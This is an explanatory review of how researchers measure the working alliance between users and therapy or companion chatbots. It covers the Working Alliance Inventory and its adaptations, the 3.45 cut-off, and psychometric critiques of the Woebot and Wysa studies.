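# Measuring the working alliance between users and conversational AI over repeated sessions

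## What the working alliance is and why it is measured in chatbots

In psychotherapy research, the working alliance is a client's bond with a helper, together with their agreement on goals and on the tasks meant to reach them. Researchers usually measure it with a short questionnaire that the client fills in after a session. Since about 2005, they have also given lightly reworded versions to people who talk with software. The alliance a user reports with an app or chatbot is often called the digital therapeutic alliance.

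### Bordin's definition

The idea of a working alliance began in psychoanalysis. Freud noticed that even his best results could vanish when his personal relation with a patient went wrong, and in 1956 the analyst Elizabeth Zetzel coined the phrase "therapeutic alliance" for the patient's capacity to join the analyst in the work. Edward Bordin, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, extended the idea to every kind of psychotherapy in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (1979). He argued that the alliance always has the same three parts: agreement on goals, the assignment of tasks, and a bond. Their importance varies with the therapy, so tasks matter more in a treatment built on homework and the bond matters more in years of analysis. Bordin predicted that the strength of the alliance would matter more for change than its kind, and that its strength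 would depend on how well the personalities of therapist and patient suited the demands of the work.

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) includes an exchange that illustrates the parts of the alliance, taken from the fifth session of a cognitive behavioural therapy for generalised anxiety. The client wants to get over recent worries (the goal) and has agreed to keep a diary of situations and thoughts (the task). He calls the diary "damned silly stuff", yet offers to do whatever the therapist, as the expert, tells him. Instead of accepting, the therapist says they need a common understanding of how to proceed, asks what exactly felt silly, and learns that the client is afraid of what an honest look at himself might stir up. The client's ability to admit this shows the bond. The therapist then suggests that there may be smaller steps. Agreement in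 Bordin's sense often comes from this sort of bargaining, and the therapist would not have built it by simply accepting the client's offer.

Rapport, trust and satisfaction overlap with the alliance but are distinct from it. Rapport is ease and warmth in conversation, which two strangers on a train can have without a shared goal. Trust is the expectation that another will be dependable and responsive to one's needs. It is part of the bond, but a patient can trust a surgeon completely and still disagree about whether to operate. Satisfaction is a person's judgement of a service. Researchers measure it separately from the alliance, and *Responsible Relations*, a review of text-based therapy, lists two studies in which the alliance strongly predicted it.

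Attachment is a tie in which someone seeks closeness and comfort from a particular person and suffers when separated from them. A working alliance can exist without attachment, since a client can work well with a therapist for twelve weeks and feel no distress when therapy ends. But attachment style is related to the alliance. According to *An updated meta-analysis of the relation between adult attachment style and working* (2024), earlier pooled studies found that clients with more anxious or more avoidant attachment styles report weaker alliances.

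### How strongly the alliance predicts recovery

Therapy researchers care about the alliance because it predicts who gets better. Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 independent samples, with more than 30,000 patients, from studies published between 1978 and 2017. In face-to-face therapy, the correlation between alliance and outcome was r = .278 (95% confidence interval .256 to .299). Squaring that correlation shows that the alliance accounts for about 8% of the variance in outcome between clients. If both measures follow a bell curve and two clients are picked at random, the client with the higher alliance score will have the better outcome about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if alliance and outcome were unrelated.

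That correlation is modest but steady. A 2011 meta-analysis found the same figure to three decimal places, and the type of therapy made no significant difference. Results from individual studies still vary widely around the average. The correlation was only .14 among people treated for substance use and .15 for eating disorders, compared with .26 for depression. The studies also used 39 different instruments, and the best-established of these share less than half their variance.

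The 2018 analysis found almost the same correlation, .275, in 23 samples of therapy by internet, email, video or telephone. A larger update, *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026), covers 40 samples and 2,864 participants and puts the overall correlation lower, at .21, or about 4% of variance. Agreement on tasks predicted outcome best (r = .25), followed by agreement on goals (.19) and the bond (.12), which suggests that warmth may not be the active ingredient online.

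### Does the alliance cause improvement?

A correlation of this kind has an obvious rival explanation. Clients who start to feel better in the first weeks may come to like their therapist and to believe in the treatment, in which case a good alliance is a by-product of recovery. The timing of the measurements gives this some support. When researchers measured the alliance in the first five sessions it correlated .22 with outcome, which is about 5% of variance, and when they measured it near the end the figure rose to .30. By then clients know how things have gone. (Flückiger and colleagues offer a duller reason, that two things measured close together in time usually correlate more.)

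Sixty-six studies allow a direct test of the by-product explanation because they reported the correlation both raw and adjusted for factors such as severity at intake and early symptom change. The raw correlation was .25 and the adjusted one was .22, a difference that was not significant. So early improvement does not explain most of the correlation, provided the original researchers adjusted for the right factors.

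Studies that follow the same client from session to session provide better evidence. The review *Psychotherapy Works* points out that most of the pooled studies measured the alliance only once. A single measurement cannot show whether the alliance or the symptoms changed first. In the session-by-session studies, a rise in a client's alliance tends to precede a drop in symptoms. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022) describes a "positive upward spiral" in which a stronger alliance helps reduce symptoms and reduced symptoms help strengthen the alliance.

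Nobody has run a randomized experiment on the alliance. Flückiger and colleagues consider one impossible in human therapy, because no ethics board would let a researcher randomly assign patients to a bad relationship with their therapist. With a chatbot, a programmer can remove the friendliness, leave the rest of the system unchanged, and randomly assign users to either version.

### The exercise adviser of 2005

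In the first long study of the working alliance with a machine, *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore and Picard built an animated exercise adviser called Laura, who spoke with a synthetic voice and moved her hands and face. Users talked with her for about ten minutes a day on their home computers, choosing what to say from menus. The goal was for users to do at least thirty minutes of moderate activity on most days.

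Bickmore and Picard randomly assigned 101 people to three conditions for 30 days. Everyone got a pedometer, progress charts and reading material about walking, and the control group got nothing else. The second group also talked with a non-relational version of Laura, which set goals and followed up on them politely but impersonally. The third group talked with a relational version, which made small talk and jokes, addressed users as a friend would, responded to bad moods with sympathy, referred back to earlier conversations and appeared to stand closer to the screen.

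The two groups with an adviser filled in the 36-item Working Alliance Inventory on day 7 and day 27. Bickmore and Picard chose day 7 because the alliance in human therapy seems to level off around the seventh session. They also softened some items for a machine, so that a statement about Laura understanding the user gained the words "at least in the best way she can". These were the mean scores, on a scale from 1 to 7:

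| | Day 7, non-relational | Day 7, relational | Day 27, non-relational | Day 27, relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 4.30 | 4.51 | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Task | 5.13 | 5.27 | 5.11 | 5.21 |
| Goal | 4.97 | 4.81 | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| All items | 4.80 | 4.86 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

Only the bond differed significantly between the versions, and the difference was small. Bickmore and Picard used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the direction they expected. In a two-tailed test, the day 7 result (t = 1.75) would not have been significant. Recomputing from the published means and standard deviations gives smaller t values, around 0.9 for day 7 and 1.2 for day 27. An adjustment in the analysis may explain the discrepancy, but the bond effect looks fragile.

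Other signs of attachment to Laura were clearer. On the last day, participants could choose a plain or a sentimental goodbye from the menu, and 69% of the relational group chose the sentimental one, compared with 35% of the other group. Three people, all from the relational group, pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running.

Exercise rose in all three groups during the month and fell again afterwards, with no difference between the two Lauras. Bickmore and Picard suggest that the sample was too small and the month too short, and that a stronger bond may do little unless agreement on goals and tasks also improves. The 2026 figures for internet-based treatment, where the bond predicts outcome least, fit the last suggestion fairly well.

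### What people are rating now

Lederman and D'Alfonso (2021) point out in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance* that researchers use the term for everything from video sessions with a human therapist to conversations with an artificial one. Even with conversational agents (programs that talk with users in text or speech), a person might be asked to rate four rather different things. These differ most in whether the user and the system have agreed on anything.

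Scripted therapy bots, such as Woebot, Wysa and Tess, came first. *Waiting for a digital therapist* (Grodniewicz and Hohol, 2023) reproduces part of a Woebot conversation. The user types that they feel bad, then mostly picks from prepared replies. At several points the menu holds only one reply, such as "Okay" or "I see". The bot leads the user through a standard exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which they identify a gloomy thought and check it for distortions. The conversation has a goal, but the designers chose it. The user agrees to it by going along, perhaps with a choice between two exercises, and cannot negotiate it as the client with the diary did.

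Therapy bots built on large language models compose their replies instead of selecting them. Such a bot can ask what the user wants to work on, propose an exercise and change it when the user objects. All three parts of Bordin's alliance could exist most clearly in this type of bot, provided its designers have set it up to keep a goal from one session to the next.

It is less clear how the working alliance applies to general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many people turn to them for emotional support, but also use them for unrelated tasks such as writing a cover letter. Any goal comes from the user and may last for only one conversation. Some users set out a plan and return to it weekly, while others just want to complain about their boss, so an average alliance score over both groups mixes two activities.

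Companion chatbots, such as Replika, are presented as a friend or partner, with no agreed therapeutic goal. According to the American Psychological Association, as cited by Grodniewicz and Hohol, therapy differs from talking with a friend because the therapist has professional training, the relationship focuses only on the client's well-being, and the two agree on a structure of meetings. Companion chatbots lack all three by design. Their users can still fill in the questionnaire, but the answers can be misleading. One task item in the Laura study read "The things that Laura is asking me to do don't make sense." Someone whose companion never asks them to do anything may well disagree with that statement, and disagreement is scored as a stronger alliance.

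### Some terms for judging a questionnaire

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, examines whether a score can be trusted, and a few of its terms appear often in work on chatbots.

Reliability is freedom from measurement error. If a user fills in the form twice within an hour without talking to the chatbot in between, the two scores should be close. Researchers more often report internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to a form's items correlate, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The four main alliance instruments for human therapy reach .81 to .87. But a person who agrees with every statement also produces consistent answers. Martins, Jolić Marjanović and colleagues, in *Evaluation of assessment instruments for working alliance in psychological interventions with adolescents*, warn that with only one questionnaire per person it is hard to tell this habit from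 a real difference in alliance.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is meant to measure. If users report excellent agreement on goals with a chatbot that has never mentioned a goal, the items are measuring something else, probably how much users like the chatbot. A questionnaire can be highly reliable and still have low construct validity.

Factor structure is how the items group together in people's answers. Bordin's theory implies three groups. If users who endorse a goal item always endorse the task items to the same degree, the goal and task items form a single "agreement" factor, and scoring them separately adds no information.

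Measurement invariance means that the items work the same way in two groups. Without it, researchers cannot compare the groups' scores, so any claim that a chatbot matches a human therapist in alliance depends on it. For example, a client who rates the item "I feel that my therapist appreciates me" for a human is reporting a belief about that person's feelings, but a user who rates it for a chatbot may only be describing its polite wording, in which case a 4 means something different for each. Flückiger and colleagues note that the item's meaning may also change within one treatment, between the first session and later ones in which client and therapist have reached painful subjects. Researchers seldom test for invariance. Martins and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of alliance measures for adolescents and found almost no evidence on it.

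A ceiling effect occurs when answers crowd at the top of a scale. The WAI-SR, a 12-item short form of the inventory, averages answers into a score from 1 to 5. If two users both score 5 in the first week, their scores cannot show whether one feels much closer to the chatbot than the other, and neither score can rise by the fourth week.

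## Choosing a questionnaire and adapting its wording

An evaluator can measure users' alliance with a chatbot by changing a few words in a questionnaire written for human therapy, or by using one written for software. The older therapy questionnaires allow comparison with decades of therapy research, but some of their items make little sense when the helper is a program. The newer software questionnaires fit better but have much less evidence to support them.

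### The Working Alliance Inventory and its short form

Adam Horvath drafted the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI) for a doctoral thesis in 1981, and he and Leslie Greenberg published it in 1989. It has 36 items, 12 for each of Bordin's three parts of the alliance. Clients rate each statement from 1 (never) to 7 (always), so totals run from 36 to 252. The Rehabilitation Measures Database's *Working Alliance Inventory* entry lists a completion time of five to ten minutes, which is too long to be a reasonable request after a ten-minute chat.

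A 12-item version appeared the same year. Hatcher and Gillaspy (2006) tested both forms on two samples of 231 and 235 people and found that the answers did not group the way either form assumed. They picked a new set of 12 items using one sample and checked it on the other. The result, the WAI-SR, separates goal, task and bond more cleanly.

In *The Working Alliance Inventory's Measurement Properties*, Paap, Karel and colleagues (2022) attribute part of the improvement to dropping negatively worded items. The drawback is that a client who ticks "always" for every item gets a perfect 5 on the WAI-SR. On the 36-item form, the same client loses points because the negative items are reverse-scored.

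The WAI-SR has three subscales of four items each, and the scorer averages the items to get a score for each subscale and a total. WorldVistA's *WAI-SR (53) MH TEST/SURVEY SPEC (601.712)*, a specification for health-record software, lists the response options as seldom, sometimes, fairly often, very often and always. Because "never" is not an option, a user who thinks a chatbot cannot like anyone has to choose "seldom" or skip the item about being liked.

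Some studies score the form differently. *The working alliance in stuttering treatment* used seven response options and added up the answers, for a total between 12 and 84. Herrero, Vara and colleagues (2020), in *Working Alliance Inventory for Online Interventions-Short Form (WAI-TECH-SF)*, did the same with an adapted version and reported a mean of 57.84. That is 4.82 per item on a 1-to-7 scale, so it can't be compared directly with a chatbot's 3.6 on a 1-to-5 scale. Subtracting 1, multiplying by four sixths and adding 1 converts it to 3.55 on the 1-to-5 scale. The result is approximate because the response options have different labels.

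Paap and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of the Working Alliance Inventory's measurement properties and counted 44 versions of the inventory. They rated its content validity (whether the items cover the right things) as insufficient, mainly because hardly anyone had asked patients or professionals about the items. Horvath and Greenberg piloted the original on 29 graduate students, who were not therapy clients, and did not ask them whether the items were relevant or easy to understand. Paap and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria, which come from biomedical research, may not suit the inventory.

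Chatbot researchers tend to describe the WAI-SR as "well-established", which is true for human therapy. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (2026) justifies using it by citing its internal consistency (above .80) and its correlation with another alliance questionnaire (above .64). Those figures come from psychotherapy, so they are a good reason to use the WAI-SR to measure alliance with a therapist, but a much weaker reason to use it for a program.

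### Where the cut-off of 3.45 came from

Studies of both Woebot and Wysa describe a bond score of 3.45 or more as "high". That threshold comes from *The working alliance in a randomized controlled trial* (Jasper, Weise and colleagues, 2014), which compared internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy with group sessions for people with chronic tinnitus. Sixty-four patients completed the WAI-SR at all three measurement points, 38 in the internet treatment and 26 in the groups.

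Jasper and colleagues could find no suitable norms, so they defined their own labels from the response options, without reference to who improved. They called an average of up to 2.44 low, 2.45 to 3.44 medium, and 3.45 or above high. These boundaries are close to the halfway points between options, so "high" means roughly that the typical answer is nearer to "very often" than to "fairly often".

The label "high" was already too coarse in the trial it came from. In week nine, the internet patients averaged 3.59 and the group patients averaged 4.20. Both averages count as high, even though the group patients scored significantly higher on most of the scales.

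*Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) applied the cut-off to the bond scores of 36,070 Woebot users. Their mean bond score was 3.84, which counts as high. Their mean total score was 3.36, which the same cut-off would class as a medium alliance, with means of 3.25 for goals and 2.99 for tasks. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, also applied the cut-off to the bond score, which averaged 3.98 among 1,205 users. The mean total score of 3.64 was also above the cut-off, but the mean task score of 3.33 was not. The companies that make the two bots employed most or all of the researchers.

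A later protocol for a Wysa study, *Delivery of a Mental Health Intervention for Chronic Pain*, gives 3.59 as the threshold for a high score. This was the average for Jasper's internet patients in week nine, so the threshold may have started as a sample mean. An evaluator can drop the label "high" and report the mean and spread of each subscale without losing any information.

### Replacing "therapist" with the name of a bot

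The Woebot and Wysa researchers adapted the WAI-SR in the simplest way, by putting the bot's name where "therapist" had been. Users answered inside the chat within five days of starting, so in effect they told the bot what they thought of it. These are the mean answers to one item from each part:

| Part | Item | Woebot | Wysa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | I believe (the bot) likes me. | 3.89 | 3.72 |
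| Goal | (The bot) and I collaborate on setting goals for this program. | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Task | What I am doing with (the bot) gives me new ways of looking at my problem. | 2.93 | 3.23 |

Some of Woebot's scripts reminded users that it was not a person. It does not literally like anyone, so the closest available answer to each of these items is "seldom". The average answer was close to "very often". Perhaps some users did believe that Woebot liked them. Others may have been rating its wording or playing along with a character they enjoyed. All of these would produce the same score. For a bot built on a large language model, the literal answer is more open to dispute, but users are no better placed to know it.

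Other bond items have similar problems. One is about whether the bot cares for the user even when it disapproves of what they do, which assumes that the bot can disapprove. Another is "Woebot and I respect each other", but users can report only their own respect for the bot. This item had the highest mean of all twelve for both bots, 4.20 for Woebot and 4.40 for Wysa.

A researcher could check the goal item against a transcript to see whether the bot invited the user to choose a goal and worked from the answer. If the designers fixed the goal in advance and the user just tapped "Okay", the truthful answer is "seldom". *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, a trial of a Polish bot called Fido, treats the goal and task items as less relevant because Fido did not set goals or tasks, and it reports the bond average next to the total. This is reasonable, but it gives more weight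 to the bond items, which are the hardest to take literally.

The task item keeps its meaning best when a bot's name replaces the therapist's. Only the user knows whether an exercise has given them a new way of looking at a problem, and the statement would mean much the same about a book. Yet both bots had their lowest mean score on a task item, about being clearer on how one might change (2.53 for Woebot and 2.92 for Wysa). This may be because friendliness is obvious on the first day, while change takes longer. Still, a total score that depends heavily on the bond items is a poor guide to whether users find the work useful.

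One remedy is to ask about different things in different items. The WAI for guided internet interventions (WAI-I) does this for programs that include a human helper. According to *The Association of Therapeutic Alliance With Long-Term Outcome*, the bond items concern the psychologist who supports the patient, and the others concern the program, for example "The goals of the online program are important goals for me". *Development of Therapeutic Alliance and Social Presence in a Digital Intervention*, a study of a mindfulness app for young people with concussion, kept this split but replaced the psychologist with "mindfulness guides".

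A chatbot evaluator could copy this by asking bond items about the bot and task items about the app and its exercises. Users then know what they are rating, which matters in an app like Wysa that combines the chat with self-care tools and optional human support. An item about whether the bot "likes me" is still just as hard to answer, so it has to be reworded to be about the user's own experience, such as whether they feel comfortable telling the bot what is on their mind. After that change, the bond score can't be compared directly with one from human therapy.

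### Questionnaires written or adapted for software

The WAI-TECH-SF of Herrero and colleagues keeps 12 items and replaces references to the therapist with "online program". In 193 patients with depression, the answers formed a single factor. The published scoring key for the three subscales also puts item 10 under both goals and tasks and leaves out item 12. Higher scores were associated with greater improvement, but patients completed the questionnaire only after treatment, and all had also seen a human therapist for at least a third of their sessions.

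The six-item Digital WAI drops the claim that the app has feelings. Henson, Wisniewski and colleagues (2019), in *Digital mental health apps and the therapeutic alliance*, proposed it after finding no study that had tried to quantify the alliance with a smartphone app, but they had not yet tested it. Users can easily give truthful answers to items such as "I trust the app to guide me towards my personal goals", which Grodniewicz and Hohol quote. But the answers make it hard to tell a bond with the app from its usefulness. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial*, which describes a study of an app for adolescents, gives "The app encouraged me to accomplish tasks and make progress" as a bond item, though it could equally be a task item.

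The Digital WAI's total score is usable, but its task score is too unreliable to use. In *Engagement With Meditation Apps* (2026), internal consistency was a good .85 for the total, .77 for the goal subscale, .68 for bond and only .40 for task. Each subscale has two items, so .40 means that answers to the two task items correlate at about .25.

Other researchers have asked whether apps need their own concept of alliance. The 25-item mobile Agnew Relationship Measure, by Katherine Berry and colleagues, adapts a different therapy questionnaire. The original questionnaire also covers openness, which may matter for chatbots because some people tell a program things they would hide from a therapist. A German translation of the mobile version has an internal consistency of .91, although the model of how its items group together fits the data only moderately.

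Tong, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a digital therapeutic alliance scale (MM-DTA)*, drew on people's experiences with fully automated mental health apps to develop a 39-item scale covering five dimensions. They tested it on 542 users of mindfulness apps and then on 58 people who used one mental health app for 30 days. They report that it is reliable and correlates with related measures. They also explored whether it has predictive value and is distinct from other constructs, but do not list either property among its strengths.

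The eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory keeps goal, task and bond in one conventional subscale and adds three new ones. Sense of relatedness is a feeling of connection with the program, its characters or the people behind it. Application-induced accountability is the feeling that the app holds the user to the work, and perceived emotional investment is how much success or failure would matter to the user. In *Exploring and validating themes of the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory*, Ashur, Saar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 parents who had used an automated parenting course and analysed written comments from 64 to see whether people mentioned these themes unprompted.

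In the written comments, 80% of the parents mentioned the tasks, 58% relatedness and 33% accountability. Only 6% mentioned emotional investment, and nobody mentioned a bond. This is weak evidence that the parents felt no bond, because questions about the program's advantages and what parents liked most tend to produce answers about tasks. The program was also a course of modules and videos. A chatbot with a name and a sense of humour gives users more to bond with, and bond is the highest-scoring subscale for Woebot and Wysa.

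Three shorter options were developed for measuring the alliance at every session, or are suited to it. In 2015, Fredrik Falkenström and colleagues shortened the WAI to six items to create the Session Alliance Inventory. They tested it in three samples of therapy patients, the largest with 1,095 people, and recommended using a single total score. Its structure stayed stable over ten sessions, which has not yet been shown for any of the software scales, but it needs the same rewording as the WAI-SR.

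The Session Rating Scale has four items, each scored from 0 to 10: the relationship, the goals and topics, the approach, and the session overall. Wang, Carrington and colleagues (2025) used it to compare four versions of a chatbot in *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers*. The relationship item covered how far users felt heard, understood and respected, which a user can answer truthfully about a bot. But their version of the fourth item measured overall satisfaction rather than the alliance. Twenty-eight caregivers talked with each version for five minutes. The best total was 32.5 out of 40, and the versions did not differ significantly. They may have been equally good, or the scale may have been too coarse and the sample too small to detect a difference.

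A single item, such as "Today's session helped with what I wanted to work on", is even quicker to answer. However, it covers at most one part of the alliance, and internal consistency can't be calculated for a single item.

| Questionnaire | Length and scoring | Main difference from the original WAI | People it has been tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAI-SR | 12 items, 1 to 5 | Shorter, no negative items | 231 and 235 in development |
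| WAI-I | 12 items, 1 to 5 | Separate targets for bond and for goals and tasks | Patients with mild to moderate depression |
| WAI-TECH-SF | 12 items, 1 to 7 | "Online program" for "therapist" | 193 patients with depression |
| Digital WAI | 6 items, 1 to 7 | No items about the app's feelings | None at first, later users of meditation apps |
| Mobile Agnew measure | 25 items | Different parent questionnaire | App users, including a German version |
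| MM-DTA | 39 items | Five dimensions drawn from app use | 542 in a survey, 58 over 30 days |
| eHealth inventory | Four subscales | Adds relatedness, accountability and emotional investment | 16 interviews and 64 written comments in the follow-up |
| Session Alliance Inventory | 6 items | One total for repeated use | 1,095, 235 and 234 therapy patients |
| Session Rating Scale | 4 items, 0 to 10 | Adds an overall rating | 28 caregivers in the chatbot study |
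| Single item | 1 item | No subscales | Depends on the item |

### Two users with the same total

Suppose Anna and Ben both use a therapy chatbot and fill in the WAI-SR after a month. The scorer averages the four answers for each part, then averages all twelve.

| | Bond (items 3, 5, 7, 9) | Goal (items 4, 6, 8, 11) | Task (items 1, 2, 10, 12) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 + 5 + 4 + 5 = 19, mean 4.75 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12, mean 3.00 | 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 9, mean 2.25 | 40 ÷ 12 = 3.33 |
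| Ben | 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 9, mean 2.25 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12, mean 3.00 | 5 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 19, mean 4.75 | 40 ÷ 12 = 3.33 |

Anna is fond of the bot but doubts that the exercises help her much. Ben thinks of it as a tool and finds the exercises very useful. Their total scores are identical, and both alliances would count as medium under the 3.45 rule. An evaluator who reports only the bond score, as the Woebot and Wysa papers do when they apply the cut-off, would count Anna's alliance as a success and Ben's as a failure.

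Their prospects may well be the other way round, since agreement on tasks predicts outcome better than the bond does in internet-based treatment. Halfway through Jasper and colleagues' tinnitus trial, improvement correlated .40 with agreement on tasks among the internet patients and .40 with the bond in the face-to-face groups. With 38 and 26 patients these figures are rough, but they are a good reason to publish all three subscales. Woebot's users averaged 3.84 for the bond and 2.99 for tasks, a pattern closer to Anna's.

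### Which questionnaire for which purpose

In a trial that compares two versions of a therapy chatbot, the WAI-SR is a sensible main measure. It has only 12 items, so participants can reasonably complete it at two or three time points, and its subscales can show whether a change to the bot affected agreement on tasks and goals or only the bond. The evaluator can use the split wording, because both groups get the same form and their scores don't need to be comparable with those for human therapists. It helps to name the task subscale in advance as the most important one, because otherwise a version that compliments users more could come out ahead on its bond score alone. The MM-DTA is worth adding if the aim is to learn about the app itself, but its 39 items are too many to repeat often.

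A questionnaire's length matters more when users complete it every week. The Digital WAI takes about a minute and its items make sense when asked about a program, so its total score is probably the best choice for an app in ordinary use. Evaluators who care most about stable measurement over time can use the Session Alliance Inventory if they first reword the bond items and test them. A single task item is enough for a daily prompt, as long as evaluators don't report it as an alliance score.

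Researchers comparing a bot with human therapy should change the WAI-SR as little as possible and give both groups the same response options. Darcy and colleagues compared Woebot users' scores from the first five days with therapy clients' scores from after two to eight weeks. A fairer design would give both groups the form after the same number of weeks, on a neutral web page instead of in the bot's own chat window. The comparison would still need a separate test of measurement invariance.

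None of these questionnaires suits a companion chatbot, because the total score is partly noise when there is no agreed goal. An evaluator can still use the bond items alone by rewording them and reporting the result as a bond score, preferably alongside separate measures of attachment and dependence. Some people use a companion for a purpose, such as practising conversation before a date. The evaluator can identify these users by first asking whether they are working on anything with the bot, and should give the goal and task items only to those who say yes.

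## Checking that the score means an alliance

The title of the Woebot paper claims evidence of "human-level bonds", and the Wysa paper reaches much the same conclusion. Both rely on average scores similar to those from human therapy. But users might give a chatbot a high score because they like it, or because they rate most things highly, without having much of an alliance with it. Researchers have ways to check for this, but neither study used many of them.

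### The Woebot and Wysa averages

Darcy and colleagues analysed answers that Woebot collected from its ordinary users. In two periods between November 2019 and August 2020, 177,212 adults registered with the app. A few days later, the bot invited them to complete the WAI-SR and two questions about depression. About one in five, 36,070 people, answered everything within five days of first using the app. The average score therefore describes people who were still using Woebot and willing to answer, and they probably liked it more than those who had left.

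The study had no comparison group. Darcy and colleagues took bond scores from published studies of human therapy and set them beside Woebot's without a statistical test. Beatty and colleagues did the same for Wysa. They invited 67,215 new users in December 2021 and analysed the 1,205 (under 2%) who agreed, finished the questionnaires and had symptoms of anxiety or depression. These are the bond scores for the two bots and the human therapies in the Wysa paper:

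| Helper | People | Mean bond score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 36,070 | 3.84 (1.00) |
| Wysa | 1,205 | 3.98 (0.94) |
| Therapist, individual outpatient therapy | 88 | 4.00 (0.78) |
| Therapist, combined with an online program for depression | 73 | 4.10 (0.69) |
| Therapist, group therapy for tinnitus | 26 | 3.80 (0.80) |
| Therapist, individual therapy for depression | 24 | 3.60 (1.00) |

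The human averages range from 3.6 to 4.1, so a bot can easily score at "human level". The smaller samples also give imprecise averages. With 26 people, the 95% confidence interval for the tinnitus groups runs from about 3.5 to 4.1. Both papers compare only the bond, the bots' highest-scoring subscale. A comparison on tasks, their lowest, might have been less favorable to the bots.

Wysa's users could fill in the form again three days later, and 226 of the original 1,205 did. The mean total was 3.64 for all 1,205 the first time and 3.75 for the 226 who answered again. The change was not statistically significant, although the abstract says that alliance scores "improved over time". If the users who came back had liked Wysa more than the others from the start, the average would rise even if nobody changed their mind.

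Beatty and colleagues also searched users' messages for signs of a bond, using keywords such as "thank you" and "love you". Among 950 users whose conversations contained relevant passages, 212 expressed gratitude and 87 treated the bot as a person. One called it "the only person that helps me". These messages are a useful second kind of evidence because nobody had asked these users for a rating. But people can thank a machine without feeling a bond with it, and the paper does not report whether the grateful users also gave higher alliance scores, which would support the questionnaire.

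All five researchers on the Woebot study worked for Woebot's maker, and two of the four on the Wysa study worked for Wysa's. Neither study's data are freely available, so outsiders can't easily rerun the analyses.

### Why equal averages can hide unequal alliances

Even with large samples and independent researchers, matching averages would prove little without measurement invariance between the chatbot's users and the therapist's clients. Psychometricians often model a person's answer to an item like this:

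x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the answer and η is the person's real level of alliance. The loading, λ, is how far the answer rises when the alliance rises by one point. The intercept, τ, is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the alliance, and ε is random error. Researchers can compare two groups' averages only if the loadings and the intercepts are the same in both. If the loadings match but the intercepts differ, they can still compare how strongly the alliance relates to something else, such as recovery.

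Suppose the loading is 0.75 for everyone. Clients of a human therapist have an intercept of 1 and a real bond of 4, so their average answer is 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4. Users of a chatbot have an intercept of 2.5 and a real bond of 2, so their average answer is 2.5 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. A researcher comparing these averages would report that the two groups have equally strong bonds, when the chatbot users' bond is half as strong as the clients'.

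A higher intercept for chatbots is plausible. A scripted bot is never tired or irritable, so users have no reason to deny that they and the bot respect each other, even if the relationship means little to them. The intercept could also be lower if users take items such as "likes me" literally. The chatbot averages may be too high or too low, and it's impossible to tell which from them alone.

The usual test requires both groups to answer the same form. The researcher fits one model that lets loadings and intercepts differ between the groups and another that forces them to be equal. If the second model fits much worse, the items do not work the same way in both groups. Nobody appears to have published this test for human and AI helpers. The closest work is *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance*, which is about internet programs with and without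 human guidance. Woebot's 36,070 sets of answers would be more than enough for the chatbot half of a test, but the company treats them as proprietary.

### How users' answers group together

A simpler check is whether chatbot users' answers fall into the three groups that Bordin's theory implies. Neither the Woebot nor the Wysa paper reports a factor analysis. Darcy and colleagues report an internal consistency of .89, which shows that the items are correlated but not whether they measure one thing or three.

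The published standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how closely the subscales correlate, because a total score varies more when its parts rise and fall together. They imply an average correlation of about .6 for Woebot and .7 for Wysa. Users who rated the bond highly therefore tended to rate the goals and tasks highly too, but many must have distinguished between the three.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Goal-Oriented Factors of Relationship Formation in the Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, looked at the structure directly by having 56 people use Wysa and Youper, another chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, over four weeks. The answers formed two factors, which they call affective support and goal-oriented assistance. The first is close to Bordin's bond, and the second looks like his goals and tasks merged into one. Trust and satisfaction rose and fell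 with these factors and did not help to explain the relationship on their own, but users' sense of control over the conversation did.

This is a reasonable first result, though 56 people is a small sample for a factor analysis and Xu and colleagues describe their questionnaire as exploratory. The two bots were also similar in that both chatted informally, accepted free text and had no memory of earlier conversations. The lack of memory may explain why goals and tasks merged. If a bot has no record of what the user wanted last week, they have no lasting goal to agree on, only the exercise the bot offers that day. With a bot that keeps a treatment plan, the analysis might produce three factors.

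Other software questionnaires have produced one factor or five dimensions, depending partly on which items the researchers chose. For the WAI-SR with a chatbot, it is safest to report the subscales without assuming that they measure three separate things.

### Telling an alliance from a satisfied customer

A valid alliance score should correlate strongly with other measures of alliance and less strongly with measures of other things. Satisfaction is the obvious alternative explanation for a high score, because a person who enjoys an app may rate it highly on any questionnaire.

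Evidence from human-led treatment raises a slight worry that the WAI-SR may partly measure satisfaction. The study of Pat, an AI agent that supports parents between group sessions with a therapist, cites a correlation of .67 between the WAI-SR and a satisfaction questionnaire for parenting programs. That is about as high as the WAI-SR's correlation with another alliance questionnaire (above .64). The comparison is only a hint because the two figures come from different samples, and some overlap is natural because people who work well with a helper tend to be satisfied.

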